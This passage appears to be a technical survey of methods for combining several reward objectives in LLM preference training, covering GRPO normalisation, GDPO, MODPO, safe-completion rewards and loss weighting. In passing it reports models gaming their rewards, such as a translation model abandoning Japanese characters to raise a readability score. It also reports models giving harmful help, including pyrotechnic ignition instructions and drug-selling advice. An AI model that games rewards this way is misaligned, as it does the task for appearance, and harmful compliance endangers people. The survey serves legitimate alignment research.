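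The table uses a reference of 6 for both objectives. Raising the detailed answer's safety from 3 to 4 adds 0.92 to its sum, about 30 times what the sum would lose if quality fell from 10 to 9. A one-point increase adds almost one point to the sum when the score is far below the reference, and almost nothing when it is far above.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which two responses get the same total when their raw Bradley–Terry rewards are added. The first response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two objectives, while the second has a 99% chance on one objective but only 45% on the other. After the transformation, with a KL coefficient of 1, the probability of the balanced response increases by a factor of about 1.8 relative to that of the lopsided one.

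They tested the method on the HH-RLHF data with a small PaLM 2 model. A response counted as a win if it beat the starting model's median response on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums, both in reinforcement learning and when picking the highest-scoring of up to 191 samples. With a weak KL penalty, the plain sum's results deteriorated, which the researchers attribute to overoptimisation. The model that judged the wins was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it could share some of their errors. The method still requires choosing priorities, because lowering the reference for one objective shifts optimisation towards the other. In the reinforcement-learning runs, they set the reference for helpfulness at the 75th percentile of the starting model's responses.

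### Why the widest-ranging reward dominates

The effect of a weight depends on the scale of the score it multiplies. HelpSteer2 rates helpfulness from 0 to 4. If a developer adds a safety score from 0 to 1 with equal weight, a one-point gain in helpfulness offsets the entire difference between a completely unsafe response and a completely safe one. A score's influence depends on how much it varies across the responses being compared, so two scores with the same nominal range can still affect the combined reward differently.

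*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when several rewards are added together in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), those that vary more have more influence on training. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how much training raises or lowers the probability of each response. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. For example, if two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so the first reward has little effect on training.

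They saw this happen in English-to-Japanese translation, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability in Japanese, where the readability scores varied more than the accuracy scores. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the plain sum of the two raised its readability score from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. It raised readability by avoiding difficult Japanese words until it stopped using Japanese characters altogether, and in one example it answered with an English paraphrase.

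The remedy is to divide each reward by its own standard deviation before adding them together. In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 5, both rewards then have a correlation of 0.71 with the advantage. The Llama model trained this way ended slightly above its starting point on both scores. GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the model trained on the plain sum.

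Normalising gives every reward the same spread, even when its variation is not meaningful. If all responses to a prompt are equally safe, small errors in the safety scores have as much influence as real differences in quality. *Quark Medical Alignment* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method for medical question answering, instead normalises with frozen reference statistics before applying weights, which keeps the scale fixed throughout training.

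### GDPO and rewards that look the same after normalisation

GDPO (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation) is a variant of GRPO, not DPO. Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA introduced it in *GDPO* (2026). It normalises each reward separately, as Ichihara and colleagues' method does, but the NVIDIA team argues for this on the grounds that it avoids losing information.

Suppose a model writes two responses, and each can earn one point for correctness and one for format. If the responses' totals are (0, 1), the average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If the totals are (0, 2), the average and standard deviation both double, so the advantages stay the same. A response that meets both objectives therefore gets no stronger a signal than one that meets only one.

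GDPO normalises correctness and format separately, adds the results, and then rescales the sums across the whole training batch. Before that last step, two responses with total rewards of (0, 1) still get −0.71 and 0.71, but two with (0, 2) get −1.41 and 1.41. Liu and colleagues also say that GDPO can distinguish between three responses that all have a total of 1, where two earned their point on one reward and the third on the other. This is wrong if the rewards have equal weights, because the two rewards exactly offset each other, so their normalised values cancel and the signal is still zero.

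GDPO improved moderately on GRPO. In a test of calling software tools, average accuracy over five runs was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and 40.9% and 39.2% for a 3-billion-parameter one. The smaller model used the correct format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Skipping the division by the standard deviation would also separate (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the smaller model never produced the correct format when trained that way.

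The mathematics experiments rewarded models for correct answers and for staying within 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved 29.4% of AIME competition problems after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO, and it exceeded the token limit less often after GDPO. On two larger models, GDPO led to fewer overlong answers but sometimes slightly lower accuracy than GRPO. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on programming tasks while testing its own alternative. Average pass rates for GDPO and GRPO differed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the three smaller models, and GDPO's was 1.6 points higher on the largest.

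The mathematics experiments also show that changing a reward's weight may have little effect when one objective is much easier than another. With both methods, models learned to keep answers short within about 100 training steps, while correctness fell. When Liu and colleagues cut the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. A gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers had a much larger effect. With GDPO, it raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

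### From a composite score to DPO pairs

A developer can use a composite reward with DPO by scoring several responses to each prompt and pairing a higher-scoring response with a lower-scoring one. For example, adding up UltraFeedback's four ratings gives each response a total between 4 and 20.

Basic DPO treats all pairs built this way alike, because they record neither the size of the score gap nor the objective that caused it. In one pair, a response with four 5s might beat one with four 1s, a gap of 16 points. In another, a response with 2 for truthfulness and 5 for everything else might beat one with 5 for truthfulness and 4, 4 and 3 for the rest, a gap of one point. DPO treats the second pair like the first, even though it rewards a less truthful answer.

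Losing the size of the reward gap also removes the stopping point from training. The rate at which human labellers disagree shows how close two responses are, but a fixed scoring formula always picks the same winner. If two responses have composite rewards that differ by 0.1, and $\beta=0.1$, the KL-regularised optimum multiplies the odds of the better response by $e\approx 2.7$. On a single pair with a fixed label, however, the DPO loss keeps falling as the implicit reward gap grows, even after the odds have risen by more than that factor.

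Doubling the whole composite reward, or taking its logarithm if it is positive, doesn't change which response in a pair scores higher, so DPO gets the same pairs. The log-sigmoid transformation also leaves the pairs unchanged for a single objective, provided that the reference depends only on the prompt. With several objectives, it can change which response has the higher sum. Wang and colleagues suggest ranking samples by the transformed sum to build pairs for methods like DPO, and their best-of-many experiments support using it for ranking. They leave open how much is lost by training on the ranking alone.

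### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

A common objection to weighted sums is that they can miss whole regions of a Pareto front that bends inwards. *Harmony Harness* (2026), which searches for better software to run AI agents, makes this argument for Chebyshev scores. The middling answer in the table is an example of a point that weighted sums miss. Among these three answers it is on the front, because neither of the others beats it on both objectives. Scoring by the minimum ranks it first, but no pair of weights does.

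But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. If it gives the cautious answer five times out of six and the detailed one the rest of the time, its average quality is 5 and its average safety is about 7.2. This matches the middling answer on quality and beats it on safety, so a model that always gives the middling answer isn't on the front after all.

The reason is that average rewards are linear in the model's probabilities:

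$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_i]=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_i(x,y)$$

Mixing two models' probabilities in some proportion mixes their average rewards in the same proportion. The set of achievable averages is therefore convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Every point on the front of a convex set maximises some weighted sum. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for the harder case of models that make a sequence of decisions. Qiu and colleagues confirm that weighted sums can reach the whole front if models may randomise, but not if they must always act the same way in a given situation. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that with $K$ objectives, mixing at most $K$ non-random strategies is enough to reach the best trade-off under any scoring rule that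 always rewards improvement.

A point can be reachable in principle but still hard to select. Without a KL penalty, maximising a weighted sum of the table's scores means always giving the detailed answer if safety has less than 6/11 (about 55%) of the weight, and always giving the cautious answer if it has more. At exactly 6/11, every mixture of the two is equally good, and training could end at any of them. Qiu and colleagues prefer the Chebyshev form because different weights pick out different points along such a line. Lu and colleagues instead add a strongly concave term, which gives each set of weights a single best mixture.

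The KL penalty in RLHF and DPO also makes the optimal policy change gradually as the weights change. Suppose the reference model gives the detailed answer half the time and the cautious answer the other half, and $\beta=1$. Raising safety's weight from 50% to 60% then gradually lowers the optimal share of detailed answers from 62% to 35%.

The argument above concerns probabilities, but training adjusts network parameters. A loss that is convex in the probabilities may not be convex in the parameters, because the network's outputs depend on its parameters in a complicated way. A network may also be unable to represent some mixtures, and training may stop short of the optimum. The front a developer obtains can therefore bend inwards even though the ideal one doesn't. *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Hairi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) accordingly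 treats the objectives as non-convex and proposes a Chebyshev method for them.

There is little experimental evidence that this is a major problem for language models. *Panacea* (2024), which aligns one language model with many different weightings, reports convex fronts, as the theory predicts. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) found that weighted sums and a method that doesn't assume convexity produced similar fronts on a bias-reduction task, although the second method needed fewer weight settings to cover the front. In *Harmony Harness*, one candidate ended up best on both objectives, so there was no trade-off between them. The clearest contrary result comes from *GraphAllocBench*, where a smooth Chebyshev reward was the most robust choice on strongly non-convex fronts, but its tasks don't involve language models.

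A better reason to avoid a weighted sum is that averages can hide bad individual responses. The mixture with an average safety of 7.2 gives one user in six the detailed answer, which has a safety score of only 3. If every response has to be acceptable, the formula must penalise an imbalance within each response, as the product and minimum do. The minimum also has to be taken for each response before averaging. Taking the minimum of the mixture's average scores gives 5, while averaging the minimums of its individual responses gives only 3.8.

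### Safe-completion training at OpenAI

OpenAI used a product of helpfulness and safety to train GPT-5, as Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025). Earlier models learned to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. OpenAI's o3 model gave full instructions for igniting a pyrotechnic charge when the request looked like a technical calculation, but refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. Safe-completion training scores the answer instead:

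$$r = h\cdot s$$

Both scores range from 0 to 1. The safety score $s$ is 1 for an answer that fully complies with OpenAI's content policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and in between for borderline cases. The helpfulness score $h$ is high if the answer does what the user asked, or if it explains a refusal well and offers useful alternatives. A bare refusal scores low even though it is safe, and a severe violation gets a reward of 0 however helpful it is.

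The formula does allow some trade-offs at intermediate scores. A fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, which is more than a completely safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 gets. Training is therefore stricter when the safety model gives borderline answers lower scores.

OpenAI compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training: one was trained with refusals and the other with safe completions. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT, automated graders found the safe-completion version safer on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on others. Its safe answers to malicious requests were over one point more helpful on a four-point scale. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% for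 the refusal-trained version. They found the safe-completion version's answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

GPT-5 also did better than o3 on both counts, but the two models differ in many other ways. The controlled comparison is more informative, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the product formula, because the supervised examples also changed. The new examples taught the model to choose between a full answer, a partial one and a refusal with alternatives. Yuan and colleagues didn't test the same training with a weighted sum in place of the product.

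The experiment used the product in a reinforcement-learning stage after supervised fine-tuning, so it isn't evidence about DPO. Reinforcement learning can use the size of the reward, which falls as a violation gets more severe. A developer could rank responses by $h\cdot s$ and train on the resulting pairs with DPO, but basic DPO would treat a rejected response the same whether its violation was slight or severe.

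## Adding the other objectives as a margin in the loss

Ranking responses by a composite reward discards the size of the score gaps before DPO training starts. MODPO keeps those sizes for every objective except one. It trains on pairs that labellers compared on a single objective, such as quality, and adds the scores for the other objectives to the loss. Zhou and colleagues obtained MODPO by repeating the DPO derivation with a weighted sum of rewards in place of the single reward.

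### Deriving the loss

Suppose there are $n$ objectives with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, and the preference pairs record choices on objective $k$ only. The first step writes the composite reward in terms of the model that is optimal for it:

$$\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y) = \beta\,h^*(y) + \beta\log Z(x)$$

As before, $h^*(y)$ is the log of the ratio between the optimal model's and the reference model's probability of the response. The second step solves for the reward that the labels are about:

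$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{w_k}h^*(y) - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k} w_i r_i(x,y) + \frac{\beta}{w_k}\log Z(x)$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a choice depends on the difference between the two responses' values of $r_k$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, so it cancels, as it does in DPO:

$$P_k(y_w\succ y_l\mid x) = \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[h^*(y_w)-h^*(y_l)\big] - m\Big), \qquad m = \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{i\neq k} w_i\big[r_i(x,y_w)-r_i(x,y_l)\big]$$

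The last step replaces the unknown optimum with the model in training and the true rewards in $m$ with the outputs of reward models. Maximising the probability of the recorded choices then gives the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big[h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)\big] - m\Big)\Big]$$

This loss replaces $\beta$ in the DPO loss with $\beta/w_k$ and subtracts the margin $m$. If objective $k$ has all the weight, the margin is zero and the ordinary DPO loss remains.

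Another way to read the formula is as DPO with a different reference model. Moving the margin inside the log-ratios replaces $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ with

$$\tilde\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{i\neq k} w_i r_i(x,y)\Big)$$

This is the model one would get by optimising only the other objectives, at their given weights. If safety is the only other objective, MODPO trains the model for quality while measuring its changes from a safety-trained model.

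Zhou and colleagues also prove that, whatever the true $r_k$ is, some model reproduces it when the reward is written this way, up to a constant for each prompt that doesn't affect choices between responses. The proof allows the model to be any probability distribution over responses, but a real network may be unable to represent the optimum. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* identifies the same problem with DPO.

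### The training procedure

Training has two stages:

1. Train a reward model for every objective except $k$, or take existing ones.
2. Choose a weight vector, score both responses in each pair with those reward models, and train a language model on the pairs with the MODPO loss.

Each new weight vector requires repeating only the second stage, which needs no reinforcement learning and no sampling from the model during training. In Zhou and colleagues' code, this stage is two lines longer than DPO.

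The reward model in the first stage can be a language model. In their safety experiments, Zhou and colleagues first ran ordinary DPO on pairs labelled for harmlessness, then used the resulting model's implicit reward as the margin. They also used that model as the final model for anyone who puts all the weight on harmlessness.

### When safety outweighs the label

Suppose a labeller compares two responses on quality and prefers one that is truly better on quality by 1 point but worse on safety by 2. With equal weights, the composite gap is $0.5\times 1 + 0.5\times(-2) = -0.5$, so the composite reward favours the rejected response, in effect reversing the label. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal difference between the two log-ratios is $-0.5/0.1 = -5$. The optimal model therefore divides the reference model's odds in favour of the labelled winner by $e^5\approx 148$.

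The loss can have its optimum where the response most labellers reject has the higher log-ratio, because labellers don't always agree. With a quality gap of 1, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 73% of them choose the better response and 27% the other one. Here $\beta/w_k=0.2$ and $m=-2$, so the predicted probability of the majority's choice is $\sigma(0.2\Delta+2)$, where $\Delta$ is the log-ratio difference $h_\theta(y_w)-h_\theta(y_l)$. Before training $\Delta$ is 0, so the prediction is 88%, which is too high. Training has to lower $\Delta$ to −5 to bring the prediction down to 73%.

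The table shows the loss at several values of $\Delta$, first when many labellers have judged the pair and then when the dataset contains only one label.

| Log-ratio difference $\Delta$ | Predicted share choosing the higher-quality response | Average loss, labels split 73 to 27 | Loss, one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| −5 | 73% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| 0 (untrained) | 88% | 0.66 | 0.13 |
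| +5 | 95% | 0.86 | 0.05 |

With many labels, the loss is lowest at $\Delta = -5$, the correct value. With only one label, the loss keeps falling as $\Delta$ rises, so it has no minimum. The loss is also higher at $\Delta = -5$ than for the untrained model, so training moves $\Delta$ away from the correct value.

This matters because real datasets usually look like the last column. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) identified the problem for ordinary DPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. Their proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum uses the true probabilities of people's choices, which a few labels can badly misrepresent. If 80% of people prefer one response, three labellers will all agree about half the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a unanimous label implies an infinite reward gap, which the KL penalty can't counteract.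 They suggest that RLHF is less vulnerable because its separate reward model doesn't fit such labels perfectly, which keeps the rewards finite.

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) proved a similar result for datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model has a free parameter for every response. At every minimum of the DPO loss, the log-ratio difference is infinite, whatever the value of $\beta$. A higher $\beta$ only slows the model's progress towards that point. The same argument applies to MODPO, since subtracting a finite margin from an infinite quantity leaves it infinite. The claim that MODPO has the same optimum as multi-objective RLHF (reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of reward models) therefore depends on labels that show how often people prefer each response.

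With one label per pair, the margin changes the size of the pair's update but not its direction. *Unified Preference Optimization* (Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu, 2024) shows this from MODPO's gradient, which always raises the labelled winner's probability relative to the loser's. The size of the update is proportional to the sigmoid of the margin minus the scaled log-ratio difference. In the example, this sigmoid starts at 0.12, compared with 0.88 if the preferred response had been 2 points safer than the other. A safety gap of −10 would reduce it to about 0.00005. A more dangerous labelled winner therefore brings the update closer to zero, but the pair never trains the model to avoid the dangerous response.

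Badrinath and colleagues conclude that MODPO breaks down when the other objectives strongly oppose the label. That is right for a single pair in isolation, but a network has to use the same parameters for similar prompts and responses, so labels on many similar pairs can act somewhat like repeated labels on one. If quality labels favour the unsafe answer in 73% of such pairs and the safe answer in the rest, the minority pairs initially push over seven times as hard, and the net movement is towards safety. How far this helps depends on whether training stops before the network memorises individual labels.

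### Replacing the label with a target

A more direct solution is to use the size of the reward gap instead of the label. Fisch and colleagues train the model so that its implicit reward gap matches the gap given by a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2)}\Big[\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-\beta\,[h_\theta(y_1)-h_\theta(y_2)]\big)^2\Big]$$

This method is called reward distillation and was developed for a single reward. If $r$ is the composite reward, the target for the pair above is −0.5, and the loss reaches its minimum at exactly $\Delta=-5$. The loss needs only one copy of the pair and no label.

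The experiments used Reddit summaries and a small PaLM 2 model. Each training set had 30,000 pairs, and the share in which the longer summary was preferred varied from 20% to 80% across sets, to create a misleading link between length and quality. Distillation did about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased data and better on biased data, especially with an extra penalty for moving away from the reference model. However, it needs a reward model for every objective, including the one that has labels, and the language model inherits any errors in the target.

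Zhou and colleagues arrived at a similar loss while looking for a way to use MODPO without preference data. They put all the objectives into the margin and label the pairs at random. Each response is then preferred half the time, so the loss is minimised where $\beta\Delta$ equals the composite gap, which is again −5 in the example. This only works if the random labels average out for each pair. If each pair gets one fixed random label, the loss again has no finite minimum, but including every pair in both orders fixes this.

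Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose IPO as a remedy. For a pair with one fixed label, its squared loss sets a finite target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the log-ratio difference, or 5 at $\beta=0.1$. This prevents the runaway growth, but the target is the same whether the preferred response is slightly or much better. *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) describes a later method that combines safety and helpfulness in one supervised IPO-type loss.

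Like DPO, these losses don't directly control responses outside the dataset. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves that a DPO model can fit the preference data well and still have an arbitrarily large KL divergence from the reference model. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that DPO variants tend to overfit because their reference model stays fixed, and proposes a method that updates the reference during training.

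### The scale of the margin and very small weights

As with any weighted sum, the effect of each weight in MODPO depends on the scale of the scores. The labels fix the scale for quality, since a gap of 1 means that 73% of labellers choose the better response, but nothing fixes it for the other rewards. If a developer used a safety classifier that scored the two responses in the example 0.2 apart instead of 2, the composite gap would be +0.4 and the optimal log-ratio difference would be +4. This would reverse the optimal ranking of the two responses, even though the weights were the same.

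Training the safety reward model on preference pairs gives both scores the same kind of unit, but that unit measures how consistently labellers choose, not how much the difference matters. Labellers may all agree that adding a mild insult makes a response worse, which produces a large gap between the safety scores of the two versions. A subtle but dangerous medical error may produce only a small gap because half the labellers miss it.

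When the margin is a DPO model's implicit reward, its size depends on how long that model was trained. If each pair has one label, DPO keeps widening the gaps in implicit reward for as long as training continues. A longer first stage can therefore give safety more influence in the second, even if its weight stays the same.

Single-objective methods also use margins. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives their common form, which subtracts a target margin from the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards. In *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024), the margin grows with the difference between the two responses' scores, so a much better response needs a larger lead than a slightly better one. Unlike MODPO's margin, which can oppose the preference label, this one reinforces it. The method produced better summaries than DPO on average, and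 on sentiment and toxicity tasks it more often gave the best available trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) lists several ways to set such margins: human ratings, the score difference from a reward model, and the average difference across several reward models. It proposes inferring them from annotations that compare the strength of two preferences.

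The order of subtracting the margin and rescaling also matters. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares two ways of rescaling a loss for each prompt. If only the implicit reward gap is divided by a scale $q$, the gap has to exceed $q$ times the margin. If the margin is subtracted before dividing, the gap only has to exceed the margin itself. MODPO uses the second method, with $w_k$ as the scale. Dividing $\beta$ by $w_k$ without also dividing the margin would move the optimum in the example from −5 to 0, and the model would favour neither response more than the reference model does.

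Dividing by $w_k$ also causes trouble when the labelled objective has very little weight. If quality, the labelled objective, has a weight of 0.01 and safety 0.99, the margin is 99 times the safety gap. When the preferred response is safer by 2 points, the loss starts at about 198, compared with 0.69 for ordinary DPO. When it is less safe by 2 points, the gradient is almost zero. An error of 0.1 in the safety gap shifts the input to the sigmoid by almost 10.

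Zhou and colleagues found that MODPO's accuracy on its training pairs developed much as DPO's did, but they didn't test such extreme settings. The smallest positive weight they reported for the labelled objective was 0.1, in both the safety and the question-answering experiments. A developer who wants to give an objective very little weight can usually avoid the problem by putting that objective in the margin and using pairs labelled for the more important one. In the safety experiments, swapping the roles of the two datasets made little difference to the results.

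### The original experiments

Zhou and colleagues tested MODPO on models with 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. In the safety experiments, they started from a reproduction of Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, and used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. They trained models at several weightings of helpfulness and harmlessness and compared the resulting fronts with those of multi-objective RLHF. They also tried two simpler DPO methods, one that merges the parameters of separately trained models and another, loss weighting, that adds up one DPO loss per objective.

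In one version of the experiment, two public reward models, rather than people, relabelled the training pairs and scored the trained models. MODPO's front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF, with somewhat better helpfulness and slightly worse harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning does well on harmlessness because refusing is an easy strategy to discover. MODPO consistently beat both simpler DPO methods. With $\beta=0.5$, its lead over multi-objective RLHF was larger, but its models diverged slightly more from the reference model.

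Another version used the human labels, with GPT-4 judging harmlessness and GPT-3.5 judging helpfulness. GPT-4 did not judge both because its content policy ruled out rating the helpfulness of answers to harmful requests. MODPO again had the better Pareto front.

The sample answers show that intermediate weights can produce a sensible compromise between two scores, but don't always. When a user asked for the US Secretary of State's home address, the model trained only for helpfulness supplied what it presented as a private address. The model with 40% of the weight on helpfulness gave an office address, and the one with 10% declined. But when asked about selling drugs, the same 40% model first refused and then gave advice on how to do it.

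The other task was long-form question answering, in which a LLaMA-7B model answers questions using passages from Wikipedia. The dataset contains human preferences between answers, plus annotations of irrelevant, incorrect and missing information. Zhou and colleagues used the preferences as training pairs and calculated the margins with public reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. MODPO consistently did better than multi-objective RLHF at similar KL divergence, including in tests with three objectives. However, the same reward models were used in training and to score the answers, so the results could partly reflect overoptimisation. When factuality or completeness had most of the weight, some models copied passages from the source text.

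MODPO was also much cheaper, as this table of GPU hours per language model shows.

| Task | MODPO | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

The saving of roughly 70% is the most solid result, because it follows from dropping the reinforcement-learning stage and doesn't depend on a judge. The evidence on quality is weaker. The study had no human evaluation and no tests on mathematics or multi-turn conversations, which Zhou and colleagues list as limitations. For every method, they tested the models every tenth of an epoch and plotted only the results that were on a front. The plots therefore show how good MODPO's best checkpoints were, but not whether models got worse with further training, as the missing minimum would suggest.

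### Hybrid Preference Optimization

Badrinath and colleagues, who work at Pinterest, proposed a different way to add objectives in 2024. They first called it Hybrid Preference Optimization and later renamed it Unified Preference Optimization. It leaves the preference loss as it is and adds a second term that scores each response separately, so the other objectives don't have to act through a label that may contradict them:

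$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\big(R(x,y)-V(x)\big)\Big)\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big]$$

Here $R$ is a composite of the additional rewards, and $V$ is a learned estimate of the typical value of $R$ for the prompt. The second term works like supervised fine-tuning that gives better responses more weight. The coefficient $\alpha$ controls how much more, and $\gamma$ scales the whole term. If $\alpha/\beta=5$, a response that scores 0.4 above the estimate gets a weight of $e^2\approx 7.4$, and one that scores 0.4 below it gets a weight of about 0.14.

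A safe response can therefore gain probability from this term even if the labeller rejected it. The rewards don't need to be differentiable, so a reading-level formula or an off-the-shelf classifier works. But because the weights are always positive, the term never directly lowers the probability of an unsafe response and only raises that of safer ones more. The derivation also averages over the reference model's responses, while training uses responses from the dataset, so the term can't promote a safe and useful answer that the dataset doesn't contain.

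Badrinath and colleagues tested five models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. For the preference loss, they used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), a relative of DPO that learns from individual responses marked as good or bad. The additional objectives were simple language, with a target reading level between the fourth and ninth US school grades, and low scores from a toxicity classifier. Computing the extra term took at most 0.4% of the training time.

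GPT-4 judged the answers against the dataset's preferred responses. On average, the combined method won 32.3% of comparisons, KTO alone won 20.2%, and the supervised starting models won 29.4%. The researchers tested safety on the most unsafe tenth of the test prompts, checking six categories, including insults and threats. The combined method's answers scored as less safe than the dataset's preferred response in 28.2% of checks, compared with 45.7% for KTO and 36.2% for the supervised models. MODPO's rate of 46.8% was close to ordinary DPO's 50.2%.

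MODPO's weak results fit the analysis of its gradient. In 22.2% of the training pairs, the preferred response was less safe than the rejected one, and in 54.1% it was harder to read. The scale of the safety scores may also have contributed. The classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, and it rated under 5% of the responses as unsafe, so most safety margins would have been close to zero.

The combined method beat KTO partly because KTO did so badly. After training with either KTO or DPO, the smaller models gave rambling answers, often five to ten times as long as those of the supervised models. A term that resembles supervised fine-tuning would counteract this whatever the additional rewards were. The gain over the supervised models is a better measure of the method's value, and it is much smaller on overall quality. The safety result comes from the same classifier that supplied the training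 reward. Its categories are toxicity, obscenity, identity attacks, insults, threats and sexual content, so it could easily miss dangerous instructions in polite language.

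## One loss per objective, and what to do when gradients conflict

MODPO needs reward models for its margin. Loss weighting, which Zhou and colleagues used as a baseline, avoids this by adding up one DPO loss per objective:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LW}}=\sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{L}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the ordinary DPO loss on the pairs labelled for objective $i$, and $w_i$ is that objective's weight. This generally has a different optimum from a weighted sum of rewards, although the two look equivalent.

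### What loss weighting optimises

Suppose many people compare responses A and B, some for safety and some for helpfulness. Let $p_i$ be the share of labels for objective $i$ that favour A, and let $g$ be the gap between the model's implicit rewards for A and B. The weighted loss on this pair is

$$-\big[\bar p\,\log\sigma(g)+(1-\bar p)\log\sigma(-g)\big],\qquad \bar p=\sum_i w_i\,p_i$$

This is the DPO loss for a single objective on which a share $\bar p$ of people choose A. It is lowest where $\sigma(g)=\bar p$, so loss weighting averages choice probabilities, whereas a weighted sum of rewards averages the reward gaps behind those choices.

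The two averages can favour different responses. In this example, nearly everyone finds A safer, but most people find B more helpful.

| | Safety (weight 0.4) | Helpfulness (weight 0.6) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing A | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| Reward gap in favour of A | +6.9 | −2.2 | +1.4 |

The composite reward favours A by 1.4. The average probability of 0.46 corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.46/0.54)=-0.16$, so loss weighting favours B. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimum for the composite reward multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by about 1.9 million, while the optimum for loss weighting divides them by 5.

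The two methods differ because the sigmoid flattens at its ends, so however dangerous B is, the safety labels can't add more than 0.4 to $\bar p$. When both gaps are small, the sigmoid is close to a straight line and the methods nearly agree. For example, with the same weights and gaps of +1 and −0.5, the composite gap is 0.10 and loss weighting settles at 0.08.

The cap helps when the labels are unreliable. If 99% of people rather than 99.9% find A safer, the composite gap falls from 1.4 to 0.5, while the optimum for loss weighting moves only from −0.16 to −0.18. Telling 99% from 99.9% takes hundreds of labels per pair, and few datasets have more than a handful.

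When each objective has one label and the two labels disagree, $\bar p$ is the weight of the objective that favours A. The optimal gap is then finite and equals $\log(w_1/w_2)$, or 1.4 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, whether B is slightly unsafe or extremely dangerous. When the labels agree, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, as in ordinary DPO.

If the objectives are labelled on separate sets of prompts, as in HH-RLHF, each preference pair contributes to only one objective's loss. The weights then matter only because the network uses the same parameters for all prompts.

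### The same averaging across groups of people

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) studies DPO on pooled labels from people with different preferences. The algebra is the same, with each group's share of the population in place of a weight.

In one example, three equally large groups rate summaries. The first group gives a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. The second gives the long summary 0, the medium one 1 and the short one 4. The third gives the medium summary 1 and the others 0. The average reward is 1.33 for the long and short summaries and 1 for the medium one. But a randomly chosen person prefers the medium summary to each alternative 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks it first.

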